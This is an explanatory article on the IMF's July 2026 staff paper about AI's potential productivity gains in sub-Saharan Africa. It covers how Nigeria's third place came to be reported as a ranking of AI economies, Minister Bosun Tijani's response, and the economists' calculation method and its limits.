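# The IMF's July 2026 paper on AI in Africa and Nigeria's standing as an AI economy

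## What did the IMF say about Nigeria, and how did the minister respond?

In July 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) might benefit the economies of sub-Saharan Africa. The IMF, which has about 190 member countries, lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and reviews its members' economic policies. A chart in the paper showed the five countries in the region with the largest estimated productivity gains from AI, with Nigeria third. By the end of the month, news outlets were presenting the chart as a ranking of AI economies, and Bosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister in charge of digital policy, had welcomed the paper as support for what his ministry was already doing.

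### From a staff paper to a headline

In *Unlocking the Potential*, nine IMF staff members set out to estimate how much AI could add to output across the region and to explain what stands in the way (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026). The IMF's African Department published it as a departmental paper, part of a series for staff research on questions that concern a whole region or several countries. The views in such a paper are its authors' own and, according to the disclaimer, do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board, whose directors act for the member countries.

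The Board gives its view on Nigeria in a different kind of document. Under Article IV of the Fund's founding agreement, IMF staff regularly hold talks with each member's officials and write a report, which the Board then discusses. The IMF's *Nigeria 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), for example, includes a statement by the Board's chair and a summary of the directors' views when they considered the report on 13 June 2025. *Unlocking the Potential* has no comparable Board statement or summary, although several other IMF departments commented on it before publication. A newspaper that writes "the IMF ranks" therefore attributes the work of nine IMF employees to the institution.

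The first news reports covered the region and said little about Nigeria. On Tuesday 21 July, Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) led with the paper's most hopeful figure and the conditions attached to it. Martin Schindler, the lead author, told the agency that without decisive action many countries in the region might see gains of only 0.2 percent over the next decade. "Frankly, that's a rounding error," he said. The article mentioned Nigeria twice, both times in a list of places with data centres or plans to equip them. Even Nairametrics (2026), a Nigerian business news site, put the region's 4 percent in its headline that day. Channel Africa's *AI could boost growth, jobs in Africa* also covered the continent as a whole.

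On 22 July, the Abuja newspaper Leadership reported the finding under the headline *IMF Ranks Nigeria Among Top 5 AI Economies* (Aro-Lambo, 2026). The article opened accurately, saying that Nigeria was one of five sub-Saharan economies with the highest potential productivity gains from AI. The headline left out "sub-Saharan", "potential" and "productivity gains", so it could be read as a world ranking of AI industries. Aro-Lambo named the other four countries, explained Nigeria's place by the kinds of work Nigerians do, and quoted the economists' caution that their figures describe present conditions and do not forecast what AI can achieve. One phrase in the article, that the finding underscored Nigeria's "growing capacity to harness emerging technologies", goes further than the paper, because the economists looked at a single point in time and did not measure growth in capacity.

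The wording changed again nine days later, on 31 July, when the African technology site iAfrica ran a report by Whitehead (2026) titled *Tijani Welcomes IMF's Naming of Nigeria as a Leading African AI Economy*. Schindler and Tiffin's team do not use that phrase for Nigeria or any other country. Leadership later published a more careful report, which allAfrica republished on 30 September as *Nigeria's AI Opportunity Hinges On Power, Broadband, Skills* (2026). It places Nigeria "among" the economies with significant potential, and the same sentence mentions weak infrastructure, limited digital access and a shortage of skills.

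### Productivity, cumulative gains and general-purpose technologies

In the paper's estimates, where Nigeria came third, productivity means total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. A bakery with four bakers and two ovens becomes more productive if the bakers waste less dough and sell more loaves. If the owner buys a third oven and the bakery sells more loaves because of it, output has gone up, but total factor productivity has not necessarily changed.

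The paper estimates AI's effects on productivity and on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, separately. Schindler and colleagues first estimate the productivity gain, then assume that firms will also invest in AI-related equipment, the equivalent of the third oven, and add the resulting output. Under current conditions, they estimate that AI would raise the region's productivity by 0.2 percent and, with the added investment, its GDP by 0.4 percent. Press reports often don't distinguish between the two, as when Reuters relayed Schindler's remark about "productivity and growth gains".

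All these percentages are cumulative differences that AI would have made by the end of ten years, not yearly growth rates. If an economy without AI would produce goods worth 1,000 naira from a fixed amount of labour and capital in ten years' time, a cumulative productivity gain of 0.2 percent would raise that to 1,002 naira from the same inputs.

The paper's high estimates, which assume much faster adoption of AI and gains in farming, are 2.1 percent for productivity and 4 percent for GDP. Spread over a decade, 4 percent comes to about 0.4 of a percentage point a year, which the economists round up to "nearly ½". A country that would have grown by 3 percent a year would grow by about 3.4 percent. That gain is worth having and would compound with the country's other improvements, but it is modest.

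Schindler and colleagues class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every industry can use and that changes how many of them work. To gauge how quickly sub-Saharan Africa might take up AI, they look at how quickly it took up electricity, mobile phones and the internet. Mobile phones spread fast there, but electricity is still spreading.

A country can gain a great deal from such a technology without inventing or manufacturing any of it. Most countries that electrified did not build their own turbines. The economists say more than once that, to benefit from AI, the region needs to adopt it quickly and broadly but need not be at the frontier of its development. This is a reason to be careful with the phrase "AI economy", since a country with many potential users of AI and very few makers of it may still expect a large gain.

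### Nigeria's place in the paper

The chart shows the economists' low estimate of productivity gains for South Africa, Mauritius, Nigeria, Botswana and Namibia, in that order. This estimate is based on today's jobs, AI adoption and infrastructure. South Africa's gain is around 0.4 percent over ten years and Nigeria's is smaller, compared with about 1 percent for Europe. In the GDP estimates, Botswana moves ahead of Nigeria, which drops to fourth.

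Nigeria's place comes largely from the kinds of jobs people have. AI exposure is the share of the tasks in a job, sector or economy that AI could affect. It is high in finance, information technology and professional services, and low in farming and manual work. Low-exposure jobs dominate in about three-quarters of the region's countries. Schindler and colleagues list six exceptions, whose mix of jobs looks more like that of an emerging-market economy: Botswana, Mauritius, Namibia, Nigeria, the Seychelles and South Africa. All five countries in the chart come from those six. A country gets on the list mainly by having more work that present-day AI can affect, which includes jobs it might replace as well as jobs it might improve.

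The paper also says that South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya together have nearly half of sub-Saharan Africa's data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and other online services. The economists expect places like these to get a disproportionate share of the near-term gains from AI. The region as a whole scores below every other on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which rates how ready a country is to use AI on a scale from 0 to 1. The economists name Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, the Seychelles and South Africa as better positioned within the region, but not Nigeria.

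The table compares these findings from Schindler and colleagues. A dash means the country is outside the relevant group or has no separate count in the data centre chart.

| Country | Place by productivity gain | Place by GDP gain | Jobs resemble an emerging market's | Data centres | Among the better prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1 | 1 | yes | 62 | yes |
| Mauritius | 2 | 2 | yes | 10 | yes |
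| Nigeria | 3 | 4 | yes | 25 | – |
| Botswana | 4 | 3 | yes | 5 | – |
| Namibia | 5 | 5 | yes | – | – |
| Kenya | – | – | – | 19 | yes |
| Rwanda | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Seychelles | – | – | yes | – | yes |

The top five ranks countries by their estimated gains from AI, not by the strength of their AI economies. It therefore includes Namibia, which has too few data centres for a separate entry in the chart, and leaves out Kenya, which has 19 and is among the better prepared countries. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have also announced a billion-dollar data-centre campus in Kenya. Kenya is missing from the top five despite its infrastructure and policies because its workforce does more of the jobs that AI barely affects under this method.

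For the top-five chart, the economists didn't count things like AI companies, research, investment and computing power, as a ranking of AI industries would. They also didn't assess AI strategies and laws or whether anyone carries them out, as a ranking of AI policies would. They come closest to praising national policy in the passage on preparedness, which doesn't mention Nigeria and credits the five better-positioned countries with targeted investment, institutional commitment and proactive policies.

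Other findings in the paper support the word "leading" better than the more quotable top-five chart that the press picked, because they describe Nigeria's technology sector as it exists. Nigeria is one of the three data-centre hubs. In 2024, it took in about 84 percent of Africa's venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, together with Egypt, Kenya and South Africa. Cassava Technologies, an African company, also plans to install 12,000 specialised AI chips across five countries, including Nigeria, in a deal with the chip maker NVIDIA.

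The economists also report that 86 percent of Nigerian firms own or share a generator, a sign of how little they trust the public electricity supply. In a footnote on data protection, they write that Kenya has made measurable progress in enforcing its law, while Nigeria still has "foundational organizational and enforcement issues". They also cite trials of AI in Nigeria, for chatbot tutoring in secondary schools and digital advice to farmers. IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (2026), an opinion piece on the research, picks up the tutoring example in its second sentence, which mentions a Nigerian teacher with a chatbot. Such examples of use are not enough to show how Nigeria ranks as an AI economy.

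The IMF also raised AI in a more official setting, its 2026 Article IV consultation with Nigeria. According to allAfrica, it listed cyberattacks, technical failures and the misuse of AI among the risks to the country.

### The minister's response

Tijani has headed the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy since President Bola Tinubu appointed him in 2023. Radio Nigeria Lagos' *Nigeria Taps Artificial Intelligence to Drive $1 Trillion Economy Goal* reports that TIME magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025. Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches national AI strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025) reports that at the strategy's launch in April 2025, fifteen months before the IMF paper, he said Nigeria was "positioning itself as a hub for AI in West Africa" and that its strategy would be a model for other African countries.

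Tijani's response to the paper appeared on 31 July in *Nigeria's AI Moment*, an article by Esene (2026) on the Nigerian news site YNaija. "The IMF's analysis strongly validates the direction of our Strategic Blueprint," the minister said, referring to his ministry's plan for the digital economy. He said the paper confirmed the importance of the ministry's work on knowledge, sound policy, digital infrastructure, innovation and access to capital, which he called "essential inputs for productivity and economic growth across every sector". Whitehead reported in iAfrica the same day that the minister also saw an encouraging signal of Nigeria's readiness.

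Odoh (2026), in *Nigeria Ranks Africa's First On Global AI Ranking Index*, identifies Isime Esene as a media aide in Tijani's office who had issued a statement for the ministry earlier that month. Esene's YNaija article is therefore good evidence of what the minister said and how the ministry wants people to read the IMF paper, but poor evidence of what the IMF economists found.

Tijani's quoted claim is more modest than the headlines. In the quotes, he does not rank Nigeria or call it "leading", and says only that the paper validates the direction of his plan. It does so in a weak sense, because its recommendations overlap heavily with the blueprint's five parts, which are knowledge; policy; infrastructure; innovation, entrepreneurship and capital; and trade. Schindler and colleagues recommend that governments across the region invest in power, networks and skills, help local companies find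 finance, write credible rules and cooperate with their neighbours. These are standard ingredients, so they would also overlap heavily with almost any government's digital plan.

The economists did not assess or mention the blueprint, so they did not "validate" it in the stronger sense of examining the plan and finding that it works. Electricity is the first barrier they discuss, and they give it more space than any other, but the only infrastructure on Tijani's list is digital.

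The government has used similar language in other statements. When the Global Index on Responsible AI, a comparison of how countries govern AI, ranked Nigeria first in Africa in July, Tijani called that "recognition" a testament to the country's deliberate efforts, Odoh reported. The word was more apt there, since that index does assess what governments do. When IMF staff finished their 2026 review of the Nigerian economy, Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Information, in *The Federal Government Notes IMF Assessment Of Nigeria's Economy*, welcomed the findings as "further independent validation" of the president's reforms.

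Around the minister's words Esene sets out six initiatives by which, in the article's account, the ministry is speeding up the country's adoption of AI:

- The National AI Strategy is the government's overall framework for developing and using AI responsibly.
- The National AI Trust is to bring government, industry and universities together to steer AI investment and governance; Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*, reported in June that Tijani had launched his "vision" for it.
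- The AI Collective is a network of Nigerian AI researchers and practitioners, with support, according to BusinessDay, from the Luminate Group.
- The Nigeria AI Scaling Hub is meant to take AI tools that have worked in pilot projects and spread them in health, education and agriculture.
- N-ATLAS is an open-source large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for Nigerian languages.
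- ATLAS Umoja is a plan to extend the N-ATLAS idea to languages across Africa, which the ministry launched in 2026 at a conference of the African Telecommunications Union.

*Unlocking the Potential* mentions none of the six, even in its annex or references. It discusses national AI strategies as a type of policy and notes that about a dozen countries in the region had drafted one by early 2026, but it does not name Nigeria's. The only ministry programme it mentions is Three Million Technical Talent (3MTT), which began in late 2023 and aims to train three million Nigerians in digital and technical skills.

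So the six initiatives did not put Nigeria in the top five. Policy could have affected the estimate only indirectly, by changing the jobs people do or getting more people to use AI. The economists measured AI use with Microsoft data from 2025, so an institution whose founding vision dates from June 2026 could not have affected those figures. The initiatives may still turn out to be good policy, but the estimate is not evidence of that.

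Esene also draws several conclusions that a hurried reader might take for the IMF's. Esene writes that the paper's reference to 3MTT "acknowledges" Nigeria's steps to build its talent base and adapt to AI. The economists mention the programme in a single sentence, which states its aim, in a paragraph about skilled people leaving the continent. They give no results for it, and they warn in the next sentence that the brain drain will be hard to stop without more computing power at home.

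Esene writes that the IMF "makes an exception for Nigeria" to Africa's shortage of computing capacity. The quotation that follows is genuine, but in it the IMF says only that nearly half of the region's data centres are in three countries. The IMF begins the same paragraph by calling AI infrastructure in sub-Saharan Africa limited and heavily reliant on foreign investment, and it never suggests in the paper that Nigeria has enough.

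Esene's boldest inference is that Nigeria is "an early-mover economy" that stands to benefit soon because of power reforms, better internet connections and its data centres. Schindler and colleagues do name Nigeria, along with South Africa and Kenya, as a place where early gains are more likely because data centres and cloud services cluster there, but they don't credit any Nigerian power reform. The paragraph that names the three countries is in a part of the paper about who wins and who loses from AI, and it opens with "Absent policy intervention". The economists expect that if governments do nothing, a few hubs and skilled workers will probably collect the early benefits, while small firms, rural communities and poorer countries fall behind.

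## How did the IMF economists calculate Nigeria's gain from AI?

Schindler and colleagues calculated Nigeria's gain by multiplying how much of the country's work AI could affect, how widely people use AI, and how much it saves where they do use it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method for the United States, and the IMF economists write in a footnote that they follow his method and settings closely. Most of the difference between Nigeria and its neighbours comes from the first step, in which the economists sort jobs.

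### Sorting the jobs

A bank clerk in Lagos might check forms, type figures into a computer, calm an angry customer and count cash, and AI could do only some of these tasks. Schindler and colleagues use an index, published by Felten, Raj and Seamans in 2021 and updated in 2023, that compares the human abilities an occupation needs with what AI systems can do. Scores are high for jobs that consist mostly of processing information and low for mostly physical jobs.

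A worker whom AI would make faster can have the same exposure score as one whom AI would make redundant. To distinguish them, *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) adds a second score, complementarity, which represents how far an exposed job still needs a human. The paper uses O*NET, a large American database that describes what each occupation involves. The score is based on the social and physical conditions of the work, such as how serious the consequences of a mistake are, and the amount of education and training the job requires. Conditions such as serious consequences raise the score because people are unlikely to let AI fly a plane or diagnose a disease unsupervised. Long training also raises it, because highly trained workers may find it easier to make AI part of what they do.

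IMF slides on the method give judges as an example of highly exposed but shielded workers. AI can summarise case law, but few societies would let it pass sentence. *Artificial Intelligence Implications for the Future of Work*, another set of IMF slides, describes clerical workers as highly exposed with little to shield them.

The complementarity score is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own judgement to choose the relevant working conditions. They also expect high complementarity to protect workers less if AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. Even in a high-complementarity occupation, a worker who never learns to use AI may lose out to a colleague who does.

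Schindler and colleagues use the two scores to sort occupations into three groups. Occupations with below-median exposure count as low exposure. The economists then split the rest at the median of a combined score, which is exposure adjusted down for complementarity. Highly exposed jobs with high complementarity go into the group that AI is more likely to help, and the others go into the group that AI is more likely to replace.

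Because the median exposure score separates the groups, half of all occupations count as highly exposed no matter how capable AI is. If AI became better at everything at once, every score would rise, the median would rise with them, and no job would change group. The shares therefore show which workers are more exposed than others, but they are a poor guide to how much of the world's work AI can do.

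In sub-Saharan Africa, 77.3 percent of workers have low-exposure jobs, 9.8 percent have jobs that AI is more likely to help than replace, and 12.9 percent have jobs that it is more likely to replace. In Europe and the Western Hemisphere, the low-exposure share is about 45 percent. But the share of exposed jobs that AI is more likely to replace is similar in all five world regions that the economists compare, at between 55 and 57 percent.

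The economists plot countries on a chart by the share of workers in each of the two exposed groups. They label eight countries, including Nigeria, and show averages for emerging markets and low-income countries, but they give no percentages for Nigeria. Its mix of jobs is closer to the emerging-market pattern than to the regional one, so its exposed share should be well above the region's 22.7 percent.

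"Emerging-market pattern" is also a loose description. Pizzinelli and colleagues examined four emerging markets in detail (Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa) and found India less exposed because so many Indians work in farming.

### From jobs to productivity and GDP

To get from exposed jobs to an economic gain, Schindler and colleagues use this sum:

productivity gain = the total, over all sectors, of (output weight × exposure × adoption × task-level gain)

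Exposure here is the share of a sector's tasks that AI could affect, and adoption is the share of workers or firms that use it. The task-level gain is how much using AI lowers the cost of a task. The output weight is the sector's total sales, including sales to other firms, divided by GDP. Flour counts once in the mill's sales and again in the price of the baker's bread, so the weights of a whole economy add up to more than one. The double counting is deliberate because cheaper flour also makes bread cheaper.

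Hulten's theorem, a result in growth theory, justifies such a short calculation. For small changes, it lets an economist add up the cost savings in each part of the economy, weighted by size, without tracing how every price and worker then adjusts. Acemoglu (2025) relies on a version of it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He argues that as long as AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, its effect on the economy follows from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each.

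The calculated gains tend to be small even when the inputs are moderate, as an invented example shows. Suppose services have a weight of 0.6, AI could affect 30 percent of their tasks, 10 percent of firms use it, and it makes each of those tasks 15 percent cheaper. The gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0027, or 0.27 percent. If adoption doubled to 20 percent, the gain would double to 0.54 percent.

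The 15 percent figure is invented but realistic. Economists who use this method often start from studies in which AI cut the labour cost of a task by nearly a third. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so the total saving is smaller. In *Artificial Intelligence, Task Automation and Macro-development*, a University of Ibadan study of Nigeria, Ekpeyong (2025) calculates that a 27 percent saving on labour amounts to a 14.4 percent saving overall.

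The invented country can also have a farming sector, with a weight of 0.4. (The weights here add up to one for simplicity.) In this example, AI could affect 5 percent of farm tasks, and adoption is again 10 percent. Schindler and colleagues put the savings in agriculture at roughly a third of those in manufacturing, construction and services, so the task-level gain is 5 percent. Farming then adds only 0.01 percent, even though it is two-thirds the size of services, and the country's total comes to 0.28 percent.

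A neighbouring country has the same figures for exposure, adoption and savings in each sector, but farming has a weight of 0.6 and services 0.4. Its total gain is just under 0.2 percent. The two countries could have the same power stations and laws, and the first country's gain would still be much larger.

For GDP there is one more step:

GDP gain ≈ productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

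Capital's share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other equipment rather than to workers. When AI makes an economy more productive, equipment earns more, so firms buy more of it, which raises output further and makes still more equipment worth buying. If equipment eventually grows as fast as output, the division above gives the total gain from all these rounds. With a capital share of one half, the invented services sector's 0.27 percent becomes 0.54 percent of GDP, or 1.08 percent if adoption doubles.

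Neither formula includes complementarity, so a saving counts the same whether a firm gets it by helping an accountant or by dismissing a typist. The three job groups suggest who might gain or lose, but Nigeria's productivity figure would be the same if AI replaced every exposed worker or none of them.

### The result for Nigeria

This sum gives the region's gains of 0.2 percent in productivity and 0.4 percent in GDP. Schindler and colleagues call this the current-conditions estimate, in contrast to a much more optimistic scenario later in the paper. Productivity gains range from almost zero in several economies with few exposed jobs to about 0.4 percent in South Africa.

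By a rough calculation, nearly all of the gap between Africa's 0.2 percent gain and Europe's 1 percent comes from a smaller share of jobs exposed to AI and lower adoption, neither of which measures how good AI is. About 23 percent of African jobs are exposed, compared with about 55 percent of European ones, which alone would cut Africa's gain to two-fifths of Europe's. Based on activity on Windows computers, the economists estimate that AI adoption in Africa is a third to a half of the European rate. Together, these differences would reduce a European gain of 1 percent to between 0.14 and 0.2 percent. Lower savings in farming would reduce it slightly more.

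The chart of the top five countries has a bar for Nigeria but no printed number. The value must be below South Africa's 0.4 percent. It must also be above the regional median, because Nigeria ranks third, and the economists describe the region's 0.2 percent in one passage as a median. Nigeria's productivity gain after ten years is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4 percent. The regional figures imply a capital share of about one half, and if Nigeria's is similar, its GDP gain is between 0.4 and 0.8 percent.

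The same reasoning explains why Nigeria ranks third for productivity but fourth for GDP. Two countries with the same capital share would keep their order when the economists divide by one minus that share. Botswana overtakes Nigeria, so the economists must have given it a larger capital share, plausibly because diamond mining needs a lot of machinery and few workers. Nigeria therefore drops a place because of how income is divided between capital and labour in Botswana, not because of AI.

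Coverage of the paper sometimes misses these distinctions. Even the opinion piece about the research published by Inter Press Service (IPS) gives 0.2 percent as the gain in GDP, but in the paper it is the gain in productivity. In Nairametrics' *Nigeria's AI boom depends on one thing government hasn't fixed* (2026), the technology risk adviser Henry Nduka Onyiah discusses the regional 0.2 percent under the heading "The low number is where Nigeria sits today". Nigeria's own figure is higher, although Onyiah is right that the country is in the top five because of the kinds of jobs Nigerians have.

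The calculation has no term for a national strategy, a data-protection law or a data centre, and electricity affects the result only to the extent that power cuts have already kept people from using AI. Schindler and colleagues set exposure, adoption and savings for each sector, then add up each country's total using the size of its sectors. A country with more offices and fewer farms will usually have a larger gain, as in the invented example. The economists don't publish their inputs for each country, so readers can't reproduce Nigeria's result or check whether it was given a different adoption rate from its neighbours.

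It is also less clear than the press suggested which Nigerian jobs account for the gain. Aro-Lambo attributes it to a relatively large share of workers in finance, information technology and professional services. That explanation is consistent with the economists' method, but they give no breakdown of Nigerian employment, and they describe these sectors as a small part of employment in the region. Shops and markets may contribute as much as banks, since Pizzinelli and colleagues found that middle-skill service and retail jobs are more exposed to AI than manual ones, and many Nigerians trade for a living.

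### Do the scores fit Nigerian jobs?

The method gives an occupation the same exposure score in every country, even though the work can differ. A shop assistant in Ohio may spend much of the day using a stock-control system, a card reader and email, while a market trader in Onitsha, Nigeria, may be counted in the same occupation but spend the day haggling, carrying goods and keeping accounts in a notebook. Pizzinelli and colleagues concede that their approach leaves out such differences, and Schindler and colleagues list this limitation first among their caveats.

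*Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), a working paper from the Polish research institute IBS, examines how much it matters. The paper combines the same exposure index with surveys covering 53 countries, in which workers describe what they do in their jobs. With tasks measured country by country, workers in low-income countries were about 0.8 of a standard deviation less exposed than workers in high-income ones. The standard deviation here measures the spread of exposure among American workers, so 0.8 is a large gap. Most of the gap came from differences within occupations. Another version of the paper, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), attributes about 47 percent of the variation between countries to such differences in tasks, which were largest in high-skilled jobs. The main reason was how intensively people use computers at work.

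This is probably the most damaging objection to Nigeria's third place, because the error is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Farm work scores low under any method, but scores based on American tasks are most likely to be too high for the skilled office jobs that lift a country into the top five. All five countries in the chart have this problem, but Nigeria is the poorest per person, so its office jobs probably differ most from American ones. With scores based on local tasks, Nigeria's estimated gain would probably fall, and it might well drop below Botswana's or Namibia's. Nobody has published that calculation, so this is a guess about the direction of the error, not its size.

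The estimate could also be too low. Schindler and colleagues point out that African firms have automated less so far and use more labour, so AI could save them more. They add that equipment is expensive in Africa, which would reduce the benefit. The economists also mention cheap labour as a reason to expect low gains in poor countries. An AI subscription priced in dollars is worth much less to a firm if it replaces an hour of a Nigerian accountant's time each day than if it replaces an hour of an American accountant's.

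*Disruption without Dividend* (2026), a working paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, differs from the IMF paper on how many jobs AI could help. The ILO study finds that, based on occupations alone, developing economies have less work that generative AI could automate than advanced economies do, but a comparable amount that it could assist. In the IMF paper, the African share of jobs that AI is more likely to help is only about two-fifths of the European share. The studies define their categories differently and cover different groups of countries, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the gap shows how much the results depend on which jobs researchers count as ones AI can help with.

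The job counts are another weak point. They come from the ILO's database, which Schindler and colleagues say offers limited detail on occupations. If a table has one row for all sales workers, an economist has to give a pharmacist's assistant and a roadside fruit seller the same score. Pizzinelli and colleagues used surveys of individual workers with more than 400 occupations, but South Africa was the only sub-Saharan country they studied.

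The IMF paper describes the job counts only as the latest available for each country. It doesn't name the Nigerian survey or its year, so the figures could describe Nigeria's workforce in 2024 or several years earlier. The date matters because Nigeria ranks ahead of Botswana by a margin the paper doesn't give.

### Older inputs and rival estimates

Acemoglu's article came out as a working paper in 2024, and the index of exposure is older, so the inputs reflect AI systems much weaker than today's. Schindler and colleagues acknowledge that the usual assumption of a 30 percent saving may be out of date, and they cite newer studies with gains of almost 60 percent for programmers. Doubling every task-level gain would double every country's total.

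Acemoglu also deliberately left out AI that helps people invent new products or make scientific discoveries. The model covers only AI that does existing tasks more cheaply. For the United States, it gave a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years. Economists who expect more from AI have often kept Acemoglu's method but changed the inputs. In a footnote, the IMF economists report that Aghion and Bunel (2024) used more optimistic numbers for each part of his calculation. They also cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), which uses a model of the world economy. For Europe, they cite Misch and colleagues (2025), who used a method similar to Acemoglu's.

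| Estimate | Economy | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | productivity | about 0.66% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | United States | productivity | up to 6% over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | United States | GDP | about 1.5% by 2035 |
| Misch and colleagues | Europe | productivity | about 1% over five years |
| Cerutti and colleagues | world | productivity, as an assumption | 0.8–2.4% over ten years |
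| Schindler and colleagues | sub-Saharan Africa | productivity | 0.2% over ten years |
| Ekpeyong | Nigeria | productivity | 0.51–0.66% over ten years |

The other forecasts in the same footnote are yearly rates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, puts AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 of a percentage point a year, or roughly 2.5 to 6 percent over a decade. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assume 1.5 points a year, which would compound to about 16 percent over a decade.

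For the United States alone, the same method has produced estimated gains that differ by a factor of nine. The second digit of any of these numbers is therefore unreliable, and perhaps the first is too. Nigeria's rank is more reliable than its percentage in one respect. If Acemoglu underestimated how much AI saves by the same proportion in every sector and country, correcting the error would multiply all the gains by the same amount and leave Nigeria third. But errors that affect countries unequally could change its rank, such as wrong job counts, ill-fitting exposure scores or too low a figure for farming.

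Rival estimates agree more about which countries would gain most than about the size of the gains. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it. AlHassan and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for the Middle East and Central Asia. In their cautious scenario, the United Arab Emirates had the largest gain, 0.8 percent after ten years, while low-income countries gained only 0.1 percent. A gain of 0.2 to 0.4 percent for Nigeria would be in line with these results.

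*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen 2026), an IMF working paper published eleven days before Schindler's, starts instead from what people already do with AI. It values the time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 percent of GDP, which is several times the gain Acemoglu's model gives the United States after a decade. The two figures measure different things, because an employee who finishes a report an hour early may not use the hour to produce something else. But if even a third of the saved time turned into output, the estimates based on Acemoglu's inputs would look too low for the countries that use AI most.

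It is less clear that this would help Nigeria. Fan and Nguyen find that AI use in developing economies is largely confined to a small group of professionals. They also find that countries where English is not an official language face an extra obstacle, but English is official in Nigeria.

The IMF economists' calculation also leaves out what happens after the first round of savings. If AI makes banks much more productive but not hospitals or schools, people may spend a larger share of their money on the services that have not improved, which lowers the average productivity gain. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In a forthcoming study of selected African countries, Youssouf Kiendrebeogo, one of the paper's nine contributors, found that it reduces productivity gains by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

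Schindler and colleagues call that deduction "limited", but over ten years it comes to about 1 percentage point, five times the region's entire gain under current conditions. Subtracting one from the other would be wrong because Kiendrebeogo used the OECD's model and assumed that AI spreads the way electricity, mobile phones and the internet did. The gains before the deduction were therefore probably much larger, but without seeing them it is hard to judge whether the deduction is limited.

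Of these researchers, only Ekpeyong makes an estimate for Nigeria alone, and it at first appears two or three times as high as the IMF paper's. The top of Ekpeyong's range, 0.66 percent, matches Acemoglu's figure for the United States, and the inputs explain why. Ekpeyong takes the share of exposed tasks, about 20 percent, from studies by Eloundou and Svanberg and their colleagues, which were not about Nigeria. With a saving of 14.4 percent on each task, full adoption would give a gain of about 2.9 percent. A gain of 0.66 percent therefore requires firms to use AI for nearly a quarter of the exposed tasks. Yet Ekpeyong also cites a finding by Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics that fewer than 2 percent of Nigerian firms had tried any investment related to AI.

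Replacing that quarter with the IMF paper's adoption rate for sub-Saharan Africa, about 9 percent, lowers Ekpeyong's gain to 0.26 percent. This is within the IMF paper's range of 0.2 to 0.4 percent for Nigeria, which suggests the arithmetic is right. The match is only weak evidence that the gain would be that size, because both estimates use Acemoglu's method and would share its errors.

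## How much could the gain grow, and who would receive it?

Schindler and colleagues' high estimates are that AI would raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 2.1 percent and GDP by 4 percent over ten years. These estimates are for what they call the high-adoption scenario, in which many more people and firms use AI and it becomes useful in more kinds of work, especially farming.

The economists call the scenario "policy-contingent" and warn that the gain is not automatic. It depends on governments improving electricity supply, networks and skills, and on firms and public offices making AI part of their work. Schindler, who dismissed the low figure as a rounding error, told Reuters that policy changes would decide whether AI brings the region more growth.

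### The parts of the 4 percent

The region starts from the 0.2 percent productivity gain it would get under current conditions. The economists then add:

- 0.8 of a percentage point from faster adoption in the work that AI can already affect;
- 0.8 of a point from farming;
- 0.3 of a point from other sectors in which AI has so far had little use.

These add up to a GDP gain of 2.1 percent. The equipment that firms would buy as they became more productive adds another 1.9 points, for a total of 4.0 percent.

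The job scores behind the low estimate treat farm work as barely exposed to AI. Schindler and colleagues argue that these scores leave out how AI helps farmers. Although a chatbot can't do the physical work, it can advise on when to plant, which pest is eating the maize and what the market is paying. Crop yields in the region are only about a quarter to a third of what the land could produce, and farming employs about half of the workforce, so better decisions could add a lot to output.

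Suppose, as an invented example, that farming has a weight of 0.25 in the economy and 40 percent of farms use AI. To produce a gain of 0.8 of a point, those farms would have to become 8 percent more productive, since 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.008. The economists cite trials in which digital advice raised yields by up to 15 percent, so 8 percent is not absurd. But if farmers also bought more fertiliser and worked longer hours, not all of the increase in their harvest is a productivity gain.

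Nigeria's gain from farming would probably be smaller than the region's. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigeria Labour Force Report Statistics 2024-Q2* puts 28.3 percent of employed Nigerians in agriculture. A country report by the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, gives 34.3 percent, still well below the half employed in farming across the region. If the farming gain shrank in proportion, it would be about 0.5 of a point for Nigeria. This estimate is rough because the economists weight sectors by output, not employment.

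Faster adoption would probably help Nigeria more than most of its neighbours, because more of its jobs are exposed to AI. The economists mark Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa on a chart of country results that runs from 0 to 4 percentage points, but they don't give the exact values. Scaling up Nigeria's current gain to reflect faster adoption, then adding the smaller farming gain and the regional figure for other sectors, gives a total of around 2 percent. That is close to the regional total, although the economists' own inputs for Nigeria could give a different result.

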